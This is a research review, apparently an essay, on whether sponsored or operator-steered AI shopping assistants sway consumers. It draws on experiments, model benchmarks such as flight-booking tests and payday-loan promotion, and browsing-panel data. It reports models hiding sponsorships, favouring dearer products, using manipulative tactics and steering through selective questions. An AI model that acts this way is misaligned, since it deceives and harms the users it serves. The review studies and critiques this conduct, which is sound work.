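Zac and Gal gave each of 265 participants 15 euros to spend on a piece of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used a chatbot that had instructions to push more expensive products and suggested spending "just a bit more" on a T-shirt. They spent over one euro more, on average, than those who used standard online search. Amazon users gave similar ratings to the products each group bought, so the participants who spent more did not appear to get better clothes.

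One euro is about 7% of the budget, a sizeable effect for a choice with real money. The steering accounts for only part of it, since ordinary ChatGPT also raised spending. With about 66 people in each of the four groups, the experiment can't measure well how much the steering added.

Amazon ratings are also a crude measure of quality. Most of the clothes people would consider probably have similar ratings, and a shirt that lasts twice as long may not be rated higher. The finding is a reason to doubt that the steering helped the shoppers, but it doesn't show that they got nothing for their money.

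### Investments, supplements and donations

The choices in the experiments above could not have done anyone much harm. The largest experiment on more serious subjects is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investing and health supplements. No seller was involved, but a model that argues for one fund or supplement acts much like a sponsored adviser.

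In the investment studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one. They then discussed the decision with the model, which the researchers had told to argue for one of the funds. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one of the funds. Afterwards, participants could stake a small bonus on their investment plan, believing that the bonus might double or halve.

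Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake the bonus. The manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake money. Telling the model to manipulate seems to have added little to the effect of telling it which fund to favour.

The supplement studies had weaker results. Participants compared two invented products, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that might leave them groggy and a slower one with fewer side effects. The manipulative version of the model reversed more preferences than the cards did, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version made people significantly more willing to give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

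The studies' design can't establish that people are more careful about their health than about their investments. The cards in the supplement studies posed as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the model's effect harder to distinguish from theirs. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training.

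All these results depend on the comparison group, whose cards also argued for one side. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured how much more a biased conversation influences people than a biased text does. The conversation's total influence, compared with neutral advice, was probably larger. The outcome measured with money is also ambiguous. As the paper describes it, anybody who staked the bonus on their own final plan counted, so the conversation may have made people more confident in their plans without making them more likely to follow the model's advice.

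Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The bookshop experiment recruited only Americans, so its percentages may not apply to an adviser with users worldwide.

In a more recent experiment with real money, by contrast, neither AI nor human advice changed how much people chose to give to charity. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest discussed it with no one.

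The groups had only about 150 people each, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits with the bookshop experiment, where a chatbot that displayed sponsored books without arguing for them had little effect. Talking to a model doesn't seem to change people's choices much unless the model has been told to argue for a particular option.

### Whether people notice

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the shop had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. They scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed no favouring. The average score therefore reflects both how many people noticed and how accurately they named the sponsored books. The table shows the two separately.

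| Version | Said the shop was biased | Correct share of the books they named | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

About 11% of people complained of bias even when the shop had only changed the order of the books. In the search group, those who complained identified the promoted books hardly more often than they would have by guessing, so most of these complaints look like false alarms. Chat persuasion raised the share who complained to 22.3%, which means only about one person in nine noticed something because of the persuasion. Subtle persuasion did not raise the share significantly. But the people who noticed the persuasion could usually say which books the chatbot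 had promoted.

In the labelled version, 60% of people said they had seen no bias, even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some products. Some had presumably forgotten the warning. Others may have known which books had labels but not thought of an open advertisement as bias, and Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. If so, the score underestimates what people in that group knew.

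In the earlier experiment with two novels, 61% of participants said they noticed the steering, and nearly all of them named the right book. Werner and colleagues had told everyone that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they paid £2 to some participants who answered correctly about the steering. Participants also had only two books to watch. A suspicious person could have answered "yes" without noticing anything, and the experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison, so there is no way to tell how many did.

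The assistant's steering worked even on people who noticed it. The effect seemed somewhat stronger among people who did not notice, but that difference could be due to chance. The two groups also differed in other ways, because people chose how closely to watch the assistant. Still, the result suggests that noticing the influence is not enough to resist it, particularly when the assistant's arguments are true and the other book is no better.

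Shoppers are at least on their guard against selling. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertisements in conversations that weren't about shopping. They gave 179 Americans half an hour of ordinary tasks, such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group used a normal chatbot. A second used one that worked products into its answers, and a third used the same chatbot with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30.

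Most people who got advertisements noticed the brands, but many didn't realise they were seeing advertisements. Some mistook the product links for sources. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned two online learning companies "simply because they are popular and trustable". People rated the GPT-4o version with hidden advertisements the most credible and helpful, even above the version with no advertisements.

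Nobody in this experiment bought anything. Tang and Shin (2026) later wrote in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, an article for general readers, that the advertisements had influenced people's choices about products. The evidence for that is what participants said about themselves. For example, 21 people said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, but they came from all the groups, including those with no advertisements, and were mostly talking about diet, exercise and health. The experiment is much better evidence that people fail to recognise advertisements than that the advertisements influence what they choose.

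### Whether labels help

In Tang and colleagues' study, about half of the people who got the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Four people clicked on it, while around 18 asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot", and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. If people usually respond this way, the chatbot's answers to their questions may matter as much as the label.

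The labels in the bookshop were more prominent and came with a warning, but the sponsored-choice rate was still 55.5%, only 5.7 points lower than without labels. Salvi and colleagues correctly report that this difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that labels don't work. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels could have removed more than a third of the chatbot's effect or slightly helped the sponsor.

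The comparison is also weaker because people were not randomly assigned to see labels. The groups without labels took part in January 2026, and the groups with labels or subtle persuasion took part in February. The researchers recruited both sets of people in the same way, so the groups are probably similar, but even a slight difference between them could matter when the gap is only 5.7 points. The warning and the labels always appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown.

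Most of the influence fairly clearly remained despite the labels, since 55.5% is far above the rate for either placement group. One reason may be that the models praised the sponsored books and played down the others just as much as they had without the labels. They also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A shopper who sees the label knows that somebody paid for the recommendation, but not that the warning about the other book's slow beginning was part of the same promotion.

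In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different ways of placing the same advertisement in the same answer, with and without a disclosure label. They judged how natural, helpful and appropriate each version was, and how likely they would be to click. These judgments could help a company design a less irritating advertisement, but they provide little evidence about whether a label protects people from buying the wrong thing.

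### Assistants in real shops

Most experiments with ordinary customers test whether an assistant increases sales, rather than whether a biased assistant changes which products people buy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The platform added AI to different parts of its business for some users or products and not for others. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase produced the biggest gain, raising sales by 16.3% compared with no live help.

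More people bought something, but the average buyer did not spend more. Zac and Gal could only have found a change in how much people spent, not in how many bought, because everyone in their experiment was there to buy a piece of clothing. On the platform, returns did not increase and customers' ratings did not fall. Less experienced customers responded more strongly, as one would expect if the chatbot worked mainly by giving people information they lacked.

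The 16.3% figure measures the effect of having an assistant. Some of that effect may come from persuasion, but much of it could come from shoppers getting product information, such as whether a cable fits their phone. Customers without the chatbot had nobody to ask, and Fang and colleagues say their data can't separate information from persuasion. Three of the five researchers worked for the platform or advised it during the project.

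Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes an experiment that comes closer to the right comparison. The 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites saw either no AI agent, an ordinary GPT-5.2 agent or Javo, a model trained on sales conversations. On some sites, another group could chat with human staff. Both AI agents had the same tools and appearance, so any difference between their results should come from the model. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 agent.

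These figures need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he says the study was not registered and its statistics were not independently reviewed. The paper also appeared before the end of the period over which refunds were reportedly counted. The two percentages are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Together they imply that shops earned about 6% less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent, whereas the platform's chatbot, built on older technology, raised sales considerably.

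Tannenbaum's paper also summarises an older field experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which chatbots offered customers loan renewals. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers. Telling them at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. This shows that a sentence at the start of a conversation can have a very large effect on sales. However, that was in 2019, when people had less experience of talking to machines, and the disclosure was about the chatbot's identity, not about commercial sponsorship.

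A field experiment on steering would randomly assign real visitors to an assistant that serves the buyer or to the same assistant with an instruction to sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes this experiment but does not carry it out. None of the other experiments in this section has this design.

### From the bookshop to everyday use

Whether the 38.8 points apply to an actual adviser depends first on whether it has instructions to persuade. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, chat placement is the closer match, although a labelled card below an answer differs somewhat from first place in a carousel. Google's shopping format, in which Gemini writes about why the advertiser's product may be the right choice, looks more like persuasion with labels. The 61.2% describes what a company could achieve if it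 decided to steer openly, and these experiments do not show how many companies do.

How easily an adviser can steer people also depends on the products. The bookshop chatbot always chose from five books that matched the user's request, so the sponsored one was usually a reasonable choice. In the Munich experiment on gifts, people often favoured a giver's product when it was about as good as its rival, but not when it was plainly worse and they were choosing for themselves. Steering someone from one crime novel to another should be much easier than steering a runner who needs a road shoe towards a trail shoe. People may also be easier to steer when they find the subject difficult, and the investment results are consistent with this. A shopper can often tell which of two novels she would prefer but may have no idea which of two health insurance policies is better.

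Low stakes probably made the bookshop effect larger. The readers had no money of their own to lose, and most would have swapped their book for a dollar. They earned $2 for about 11 minutes' work, which gave them little reason to think hard. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online, whereas somebody spending 120 euros on shoes can read reviews, ask a friend or wait a week. Nudges usually have smaller effects outside the laboratory, and these conditions are good reasons to expect the same here.

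Other features of the design may have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. The books and the readers who saw them promoted were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach people who might be persuaded, as drug companies appear to have done with cardiologists. The chatbots could also use only what the user had told them in that session, but an adviser may have months of conversations to draw on.

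Researchers disagree about how much that personal information would help. In the bookshop, links to the user's stated tastes were associated with success. But Akbulut and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on persuasion, cite one team that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small gains from personalisation. An adviser that knows what a user wants can also more easily find her something she likes, so it could sell more of a sponsor's products without leaving her worse off.

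Long use of an assistant could make people easier or harder to steer. Someone who has had good advice from the same assistant for a year may stop checking it, or may have learned which of its habits to distrust. Steering may not require trust, since people in the T-shirt experiment reported less trust in the chatbots than in ordinary search and still spent more with them. The fall in kept books after the debriefing suggests that users might react badly if they learned about the steering. But the researchers told participants in the bookshop experiment about it, while most people in everyday use would have to find out for themselves.

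## Tests of the models without human users

Experiments with shoppers are slow, and each tests only a few versions of an adviser. Testing the adviser by itself, with no customers reading its replies or buying anything, is much cheaper. A researcher writes a sponsor's interest into the model's instructions, sends the model the same kind of request a hundred times and counts how many replies favour the sponsor.

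If a sponsor's payment is like a drug company's gift to a doctor, a test without human users resembles a study of whether a lunch changes what the doctor recommends. It doesn't measure whether the patient takes the pill. It also starts one step later than the medical studies. A drug company gives the lunch to the doctor, but a sponsor pays the company behind the adviser, which must then decide to instruct the adviser to favor the sponsor. The tests assume the company has already made that decision.

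### Flights at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In instructions hidden from the user, the operator asked the model to prioritise a few randomly chosen airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Wu and colleagues worded this as a suggestion so that a model could decline it. A user then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

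In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The ranges in the table cover richer and poorer users and different reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when bringing up an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
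| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Of these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often but was also the least likely to disclose a sponsorship, which a single steering rate would not show. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but some models described the sponsored flight more positively than the one the user had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 95% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever.

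The figures for the more expensive flight are the models' equivalent of a sponsored-choice rate. The main experiments had no version without the sponsorship instruction, so they don't show how often each model would have recommended that flight anyway. Given its price, the models would presumably have seldom recommended it to most users, but may have done so more often for rich ones. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Some of that gap could exist without a sponsor, because a model may treat the fare as less important for a rich traveller.

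The travel blog View from the Wing made a broader objection in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, arguing that the models had merely followed instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for the user. The point about price is fair, since some people would pay extra for a better airline. But following instructions doesn't explain why models given the same instruction differed so much. The test shows what these models would do if an operator gave them such an instruction, and the blog is right that it isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users today.

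### Repeating the test

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on twelve models: two older OpenAI models from the original list and ten that anyone can download. They rebuilt the software from the published description, and their first attempt had three faults. The first involved the judge, a second model that reads each reply and records what it recommended. One judge used up its word allowance on reasoning before it reached a verdict, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%. The software also stored some replies as blank because the models had put their answers in a part of the output that it ignored. Finally, the judge could see the models' private reasoning and counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user when the word "sponsoring" appeared there, so the rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at only 3%.

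Nothing suggests that Wu and colleagues made the same mistakes, but the episode shows that a rate can be wrong by tens of percentage points without looking odd. Even after the corrections, the result depended heavily on the judge. Scoring the same 1,000 replies with three judges gave sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. Maier and colleagues relied on the strictest judge, GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also used.

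Maier and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight at 0.81. The original estimate was 0.86, but the two figures are probably on different scales. Their figure is in log-odds, the scale of a logistic regression, and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like plain probabilities. For example, the original value for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning is 0.00, which would mean 50% in log-odds, yet in the main test it never recommended the more expensive flight to well-off users in that mode. If the original values are probabilities, the figures to compare are 69% and 86%. The broader finding that many models favour the sponsor after a mild suggestion did hold up, with average rates of 47% for the downloadable models and 53% for the two from OpenAI.

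The size of the commission had little effect. With GPT-3.5, raising it from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Payment size also had little effect on doctors, but probably for a different reason. The model receives an instruction and no money, so a sponsor's payment affects it mainly by changing what the operator writes.

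Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could counter the steering. They added a sentence of at most thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the user's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. The sponsored rate fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. But the sentence also told the model to decide on price, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the rate for the downloadable models nearly as much, to 2.4%.

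A request to disregard any instruction favouring sponsored airlines cut the rate to 3.7% in the same models. Because this request doesn't mention price, it is better evidence that users can undo the steering. But users would have to suspect steering to think of such a request, and most people in the bookshop experiment did not notice any.

Maier and colleagues single out harmful products as an exception. In the test of these products, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the operator's instructions promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Wu and colleagues had told the models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models they tested still promoted them at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 replies, and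 the other models did in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues argue that people in financial distress cannot compare offers, so neither better-informed users nor comparison sites would help. That may be true, but they tested their thirty-token request only on flights. Their count could also be too high, because they searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also match warnings against such loans. They read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if they had found no errors in the sample, the true rate could still be about 10%.

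### Steering through the question

An adviser can also favour a sponsor by choosing which questions to ask before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) isolated this effect with invented products and simulated shoppers. In one example, two pairs of headphones have scores out of ten on three features.

| | Price | Unmentioned feature | Comfort | Battery life |
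|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose B is the sponsored product. The adviser asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The two products have the same battery life, so the question can only help B. One shopper gives 68% of the weight in her decision to a feature the adviser didn't mention, 22% to comfort and 10% to battery life, so she truthfully answers "comfort". A separate recommender, which has no information about the sponsor, receives that answer and picks B.

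A product's value to her is the weighted sum of its scores, each divided by ten, minus a small deduction for a higher price. This gives 0.760 for A and 0.525 for B, so she gets the worse product, B, although nobody lied and the recommender worked as intended. A second shopper gives comfort a weight of 68% and the unmentioned feature 22%. She would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, but B is better for her, at 0.801 against 0.530. An outsider who read both conversations could not tell which shopper got the worse product. Qiu and Mei make a similar point about advice to check reviews before buying, which could be neutral guidance or promotion of a particular review site.

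Li ran 40 such cases with three different instructions for GPT-6 Sol, the model that wrote the questions:

- **Neutral:** ask about a useful trade-off between the products.
- **Mild:** the platform benefits if the user picks the sponsored product, but remain helpful.
- **Explicit:** ask about the sponsored product's best feature and leave out its rival's.

The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases with neutral questions, 40% with the mild instruction and 70% with the explicit one. Chance alone would give 40%, because each product was the sponsored one equally often and one shopper in five could afford neither. The explicit instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. With the mild instruction, the adviser still asked about both important features in 39 cases, and no choices changed.

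In the flight test, a mild suggestion was enough to sway most models, but it asked them to favour the sponsors, while Li's only mentioned that the platform would gain. Li's test also used a newer model, which had to ask a question rather than make a recommendation. All 40 of Li's cases share one simple template, so the 30-point effect of the explicit instruction shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work in a shop.

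The experiment also shows that checking whether an adviser's recommendation fits the shopper's answer can miss a problem with the question. A judge model rated the recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20 explicit conversations it reviewed. The problem appeared only in a separate measure of whether the question had covered the main trade-off.

### Agents that choose for the user

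When an agent makes the purchase itself, the user may never see the alternatives, so a test of the model comes much closer to measuring the final choice. The nudge then usually comes from the shop and acts on the agent. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test shop for such agents, puts the platform's preferred products in labelled slots near the top and first in the default order. The agent can re-sort the list, so a researcher can see whether it accepts the shop's ranking.

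Open advertising seems to work poorly on agents. According to Qiu and Mei, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tended to avoid products labelled "Sponsored" and to prefer those the platform endorsed. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), Wadi and Ma found that this aversion to sponsored products weakened when the agent's instructions said it served a booking platform. An agent's resistance to advertising may therefore depend on who writes its instructions.

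A product's position in a list also affects agents differently from people. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human consumers. The agents inspected more of the products than people did, and a low position caused a smaller drop in a product's chance of being inspected. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when the models did less reasoning.

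Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often agents encounter advertisements. Agents commonly call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these tools return advertisements along with their results. In November 2026, the team found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible servers, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit "sponsored" label, so an agent that avoids labelled products would still accept most of them. The advertisements changed when the query showed an intention to buy, but the labelling did not.

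The 0.57% is a share of servers, and one popular shopping tool could reach more users than hundreds of obscure ones. The count also excludes servers that require a login. Most of the advertisements the team traced to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if somebody buys. The operator may attach such a link to a result that would have appeared anyway, so finding one doesn't show that it changed the agent's choice.

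### Simulated shoppers

A researcher without human users could try having a model play the shopper. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, compared this method with one week of a real Google Ads campaign for a jelly product. People saw the advertisements 974,423 times and clicked 3,578 times, a rate of 0.37%. GPT-5 nano, playing viewers with the same demographic characteristics, clicked 947,516 times, about 265 times as often as the real viewers.

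The simulation's average error fell sharply, to 26%, when the instructions said that most users ignore advertisements and that younger adults do so more than older ones. Assuming that 0.2% of viewers click, without using a model, gave an average error of 37%. Choi and colleagues also chose their best instructions using the same week's data, and rewording the hint about age without changing its meaning altered the size of the error by 8% to 30%. Errors this large would hide an effect of the size found in the event studies of doctors.

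More information about each person improves predictions, up to a point. In *Beyond Action Imitation*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on users' past behaviour on Tencent's platforms to predict whether they would skip an advertisement, click on it, respond with something like a purchase, or give negative feedback. The simulator scored 62% on a measure of accuracy. A larger model that lacked this training scored 60% when given the users' histories and 38% when not. With a plain prompt, the larger model predicted too many clicks and too few purchases.

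A simulator that exaggerates clicks could still measure a nudge's effect correctly if it exaggerated them equally with and without the nudge, because the errors would cancel out. Neither of these studies tested whether this happens, and *The Illusion of Choice* gives a reason to doubt it. The study gave people and AI agents advice from a system with manipulated sources and instructions. The manipulation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and of the agents' decisions by up to 28. These agents were acting for users, not imitating them, but the gap suggests that a simulated shopper could overstate clicks on an advertisement and understate the effect of steering.

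For now, measuring how people respond to an adviser requires human participants. A model test can show which option an adviser favours under a given instruction, and how often, provided that it includes a run without the instruction. It is also cheap enough to repeat whenever the operator changes the model. But a model that recommends the more expensive flight 83% of the time may change few purchases if travellers check the fare before booking, while one that does so 28% of the time could change many if travellers accept its advice.

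## Observing deployed assistants: browsing panels and shop sales

Records of ordinary use cover people who asked an adviser for their own reasons. They can show whether people accept the advice, which a model test can't, and people's choices aren't limited to a selection set up by researchers, as they were in most of the shopping experiments. Browsing panels track which sites volunteers visit after a conversation, while shops' records show which visitors arrived from an adviser and what they bought. But nobody assigned the advice at random, so these records have the same targeting problem as the medical studies.

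### What people do after a recommendation

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied volunteers in two English-speaking markets who shared their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whenever an adviser named a brand from a list of well-known brands, Iannelli and Ai checked whether, in the next seven days, the user made a Google search that included the brand's name, visited the brand's website, or visited a retailer's page whose address identified the brand, such as an Amazon product page.

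Suppose someone asks which running watch to buy, and the adviser recommends Garmin. If she searches for Garmin two days later, she might have done so that week anyway. As in the event studies of doctors, her own earlier behaviour serves as the baseline:

lift = Y(0 to 7) − ⅓ × [Y(−14 to −7) + Y(−21 to −14) + Y(−28 to −21)]

Y is the share of cases with at least one search (or visit) during the given days, which are counted from the adviser's answer. The formula takes Y for the week after the answer and subtracts the average Y of three earlier weeks.

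The main estimate covers only users who had no recorded contact with the brand through a search, its website or a retailer in the week before the answer. Iannelli and Ai call them non-customers, although some may own the product or buy it in ordinary shops. A small language model sorted the mentions into recommendations, neutral mentions and warnings.

| | Searched for the brand | Visited its website | Visited a retailer's page |
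|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended brand, earlier weeks | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Recommended brand, week after | 7.2% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Change after a recommendation | +4.3 pp | +2.4 pp | +1.0 pp |
| Change after a passing mention | +1.8 pp | +1.1 pp | +0.3 pp |
| Change for unnamed rivals of recommended brands | +0.6 pp | +0.3 pp | +0.3 pp |
| Change after any mention, customers included | +2.1 pp | +2.4 pp | +0.5 pp |

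Visits to retailers' pages more than doubled after a recommendation, but they started so low that the increase was one extra visitor for every 100 recommendations (margin of error 0.3 to 1.7). About 93% of users did not search for the recommended brand within the week.

Someone who asks about running watches probably wants a watch, and might have looked up brands whatever the adviser wrote. To check this, Iannelli and Ai looked at brands in the same category that the answer had not named, again among users with no recent contact with them. Interest in these rivals barely rose, although it should have risen too if a general interest in watches explained the result. In the answers that allowed this comparison, the recommended brands gained 4.4 percentage points in searches, 2.7 in website visits and 0.8 in retailer visits. Subtracting the rivals' gains leaves 3.8, 2.4 and 0.5, although the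 last could be due to chance.

People do more of everything online on days when they use an AI adviser. Even after conversations unrelated to shopping, visits to news, social media and video sites rose by about 8 percentage points within a day. Comparing the named brands with their unnamed rivals also helps account for this, because a general rise in activity would have lifted both.

The results were similar for users who had shown no recent interest in any of the listed brands in the category. They were somewhat smaller, at 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7 percentage points, when the adviser brought up a brand the user had not named. The second case is the most relevant to steering, because a sponsor would pay to reach people who had not thought of its product.

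### Why counting every mention misleads

Fewer than one in ten of the mentions were recommendations. Most were neutral, and many, such as "your Netflix download", were made to people who already used the brand. A Netflix subscriber who asks how to delete a download is probably watching more Netflix than usual that week. Comparing that week with her earlier ones would count the extra visits as an effect of the adviser's answer.

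Iannelli and Ai pooled all mentions and found that visits to the brand's own website rose by 2.37 pp. But these visits were already 1.68 pp above the baseline in the three days before the answer, while visits to unnamed rivals' websites were flat. The adviser can't have caused visits that came before its answer. After they adjusted for this earlier rise and for the rivals, the increase was only about 0.5 pp for website visits and 0.1 pp for retailer visits.

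The pooled 2.37 is almost identical to the 2.4 for recommendations to non-customers, but this is a coincidence. The pooled figure mostly reflects the ordinary activity of existing customers, while the 2.4 reflects people who had shown no recent interest in the brand. An analyst could easily mistake the match for confirmation.

Among existing customers, the rate of website visits in the three days after an adviser mentioned the brand was 4.7 percentage points above the baseline, but only 0.4 points above the rate in the three days before the mention. Advisers often name brands to people who already use them, which is the same targeting problem as in the insulin studies.

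Comparisons between advisers can mislead in a similar way because their users differ. Searches rose by 6.6 percentage points after a recommendation from ChatGPT and by 1.5 points after one from Gemini, but ChatGPT's users were also more active online. About 21% of them clicked on some link in an answer, compared with 10% of Gemini's users. Among people who used both, the difference between the two advisers was not significant, although the margin of error was wide.

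In April 2026, a training problem led ChatGPT to mention fantasy creatures in answers on unrelated subjects. Iannelli and Ai used the episode only to compare ChatGPT and Gemini users. They found that ChatGPT users searched for the named creatures about 3.2 times as often, although the creatures weren't products. The episode is also the closest thing to random exposure in the panel, because the mentions didn't depend on what users wanted. A fault that inserted a brand name in the same way would allow a much cleaner estimate of a mention's effect.

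### How much of the rise the adviser caused

The main check in the event study of doctors was whether trends were parallel before the first payment. That check isn't available for the panel's main estimate, because Iannelli and Ai selected people who had no contact with the brand in the week before the answer. As they point out, this selection guarantees a flat line before the answer. The estimate depends instead on the earlier weeks and the unnamed rivals.

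Neither comparison accounts for an interest in one brand that arises during the conversation. A runner might tell the adviser that she wants offline maps, a two-week battery and a small case, and only one brand might fit. The adviser recommends it, and she looks it up. She might have found the same watch that evening without the adviser, and her interest in its rivals would not have risen in either case. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised design could rule this out.

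The meaning of "without the recommendation" is also unclear. Without ChatGPT, a shopper would probably have read a review or searched Google for "best running watch", and those sources also name well-known brands. The 4.3 pp estimate comes from comparing the week after the advice with ordinary weeks, most of which contained no advice on watches from anyone. A sponsor or regulator would want to compare an adviser that recommends Garmin with the same adviser recommending a rival.

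Iannelli and Ai emphasize the finding that recommendations had two to three times the effect of passing mentions. This resembles the dose-response pattern in the medical studies and has the same weakness. Advisers mostly recommend products when people ask what to buy, and those people are more likely to go looking for products. The unnamed rivals make it unlikely that this explains everything, but users' purposes could explain some of the difference between recommendations and passing mentions.

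The rise in searches was about the same whether the answer named the brand first (2.1 pp), second (2.0) or later (2.5), which matters to sponsors who might pay for a higher position. In the bookshop experiment, moving sponsored books to the front also had little effect. The panel's figures pool all mentions, though, so they are weak evidence about the effect of order in a genuine list of recommendations. The rise was also no larger for less famous brands, as measured by Wikipedia page visits. This is slight evidence against the idea that advisers work mainly by telling people about products they don't know, but almost every brand on the list was famous.

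The panel recorded no purchases. Iannelli and Ai withheld the number of users, answers and brands as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can check the estimates only against the published margins of error. Both work for Scrunch AI, a marketing-data company that sells analyses built on the same measurements. The company has an interest in showing that advisers create demand ordinary web statistics miss.

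Some of their choices went against that interest. They explained at length why their own pooled figures were too high. They also dropped a measure that counted any visit to a retailer soon after a search for the brand, because it failed a test. The measure rose by 0.28 pp, but when they counted visits before the search instead, the rise was 0.36 pp, so the first rise could have been coincidence.

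The recommendations in the panel had no known sponsor. Under the reward reading of the comparison with doctors, they are evidence about the second effect, that of advice on choice. If a sponsor's money raised the share of answers recommending its watch by 20 percentage points, and each recommendation raised the chance of a visit to a retailer's page by 1.0 percentage point, there would be two extra visitors per 1,000 answers. The persuading chatbot in the bookshop changed the picks of nearly 39 people in 100, but everyone there had to pick a book within minutes. Many users of a real adviser are months away from buying anything or are only curious.

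### Sales that shops credit to ChatGPT

In August 2024, ChatGPT began including links to online shops in its answers. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) studied what happened after people clicked these links. Grips Intelligence, a market-intelligence company, gave them access to the Google Analytics accounts of 973 shops with combined annual revenue of about $20 billion. These accounts record how each visitor arrived and whether the visit ended in a purchase. ChatGPT had no advertisements at the time, so all the links were unpaid.

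The table covers February to August 2025. The revenue figures are simple totals divided by the number of visits. The last column is adjusted for shop, device type and month.

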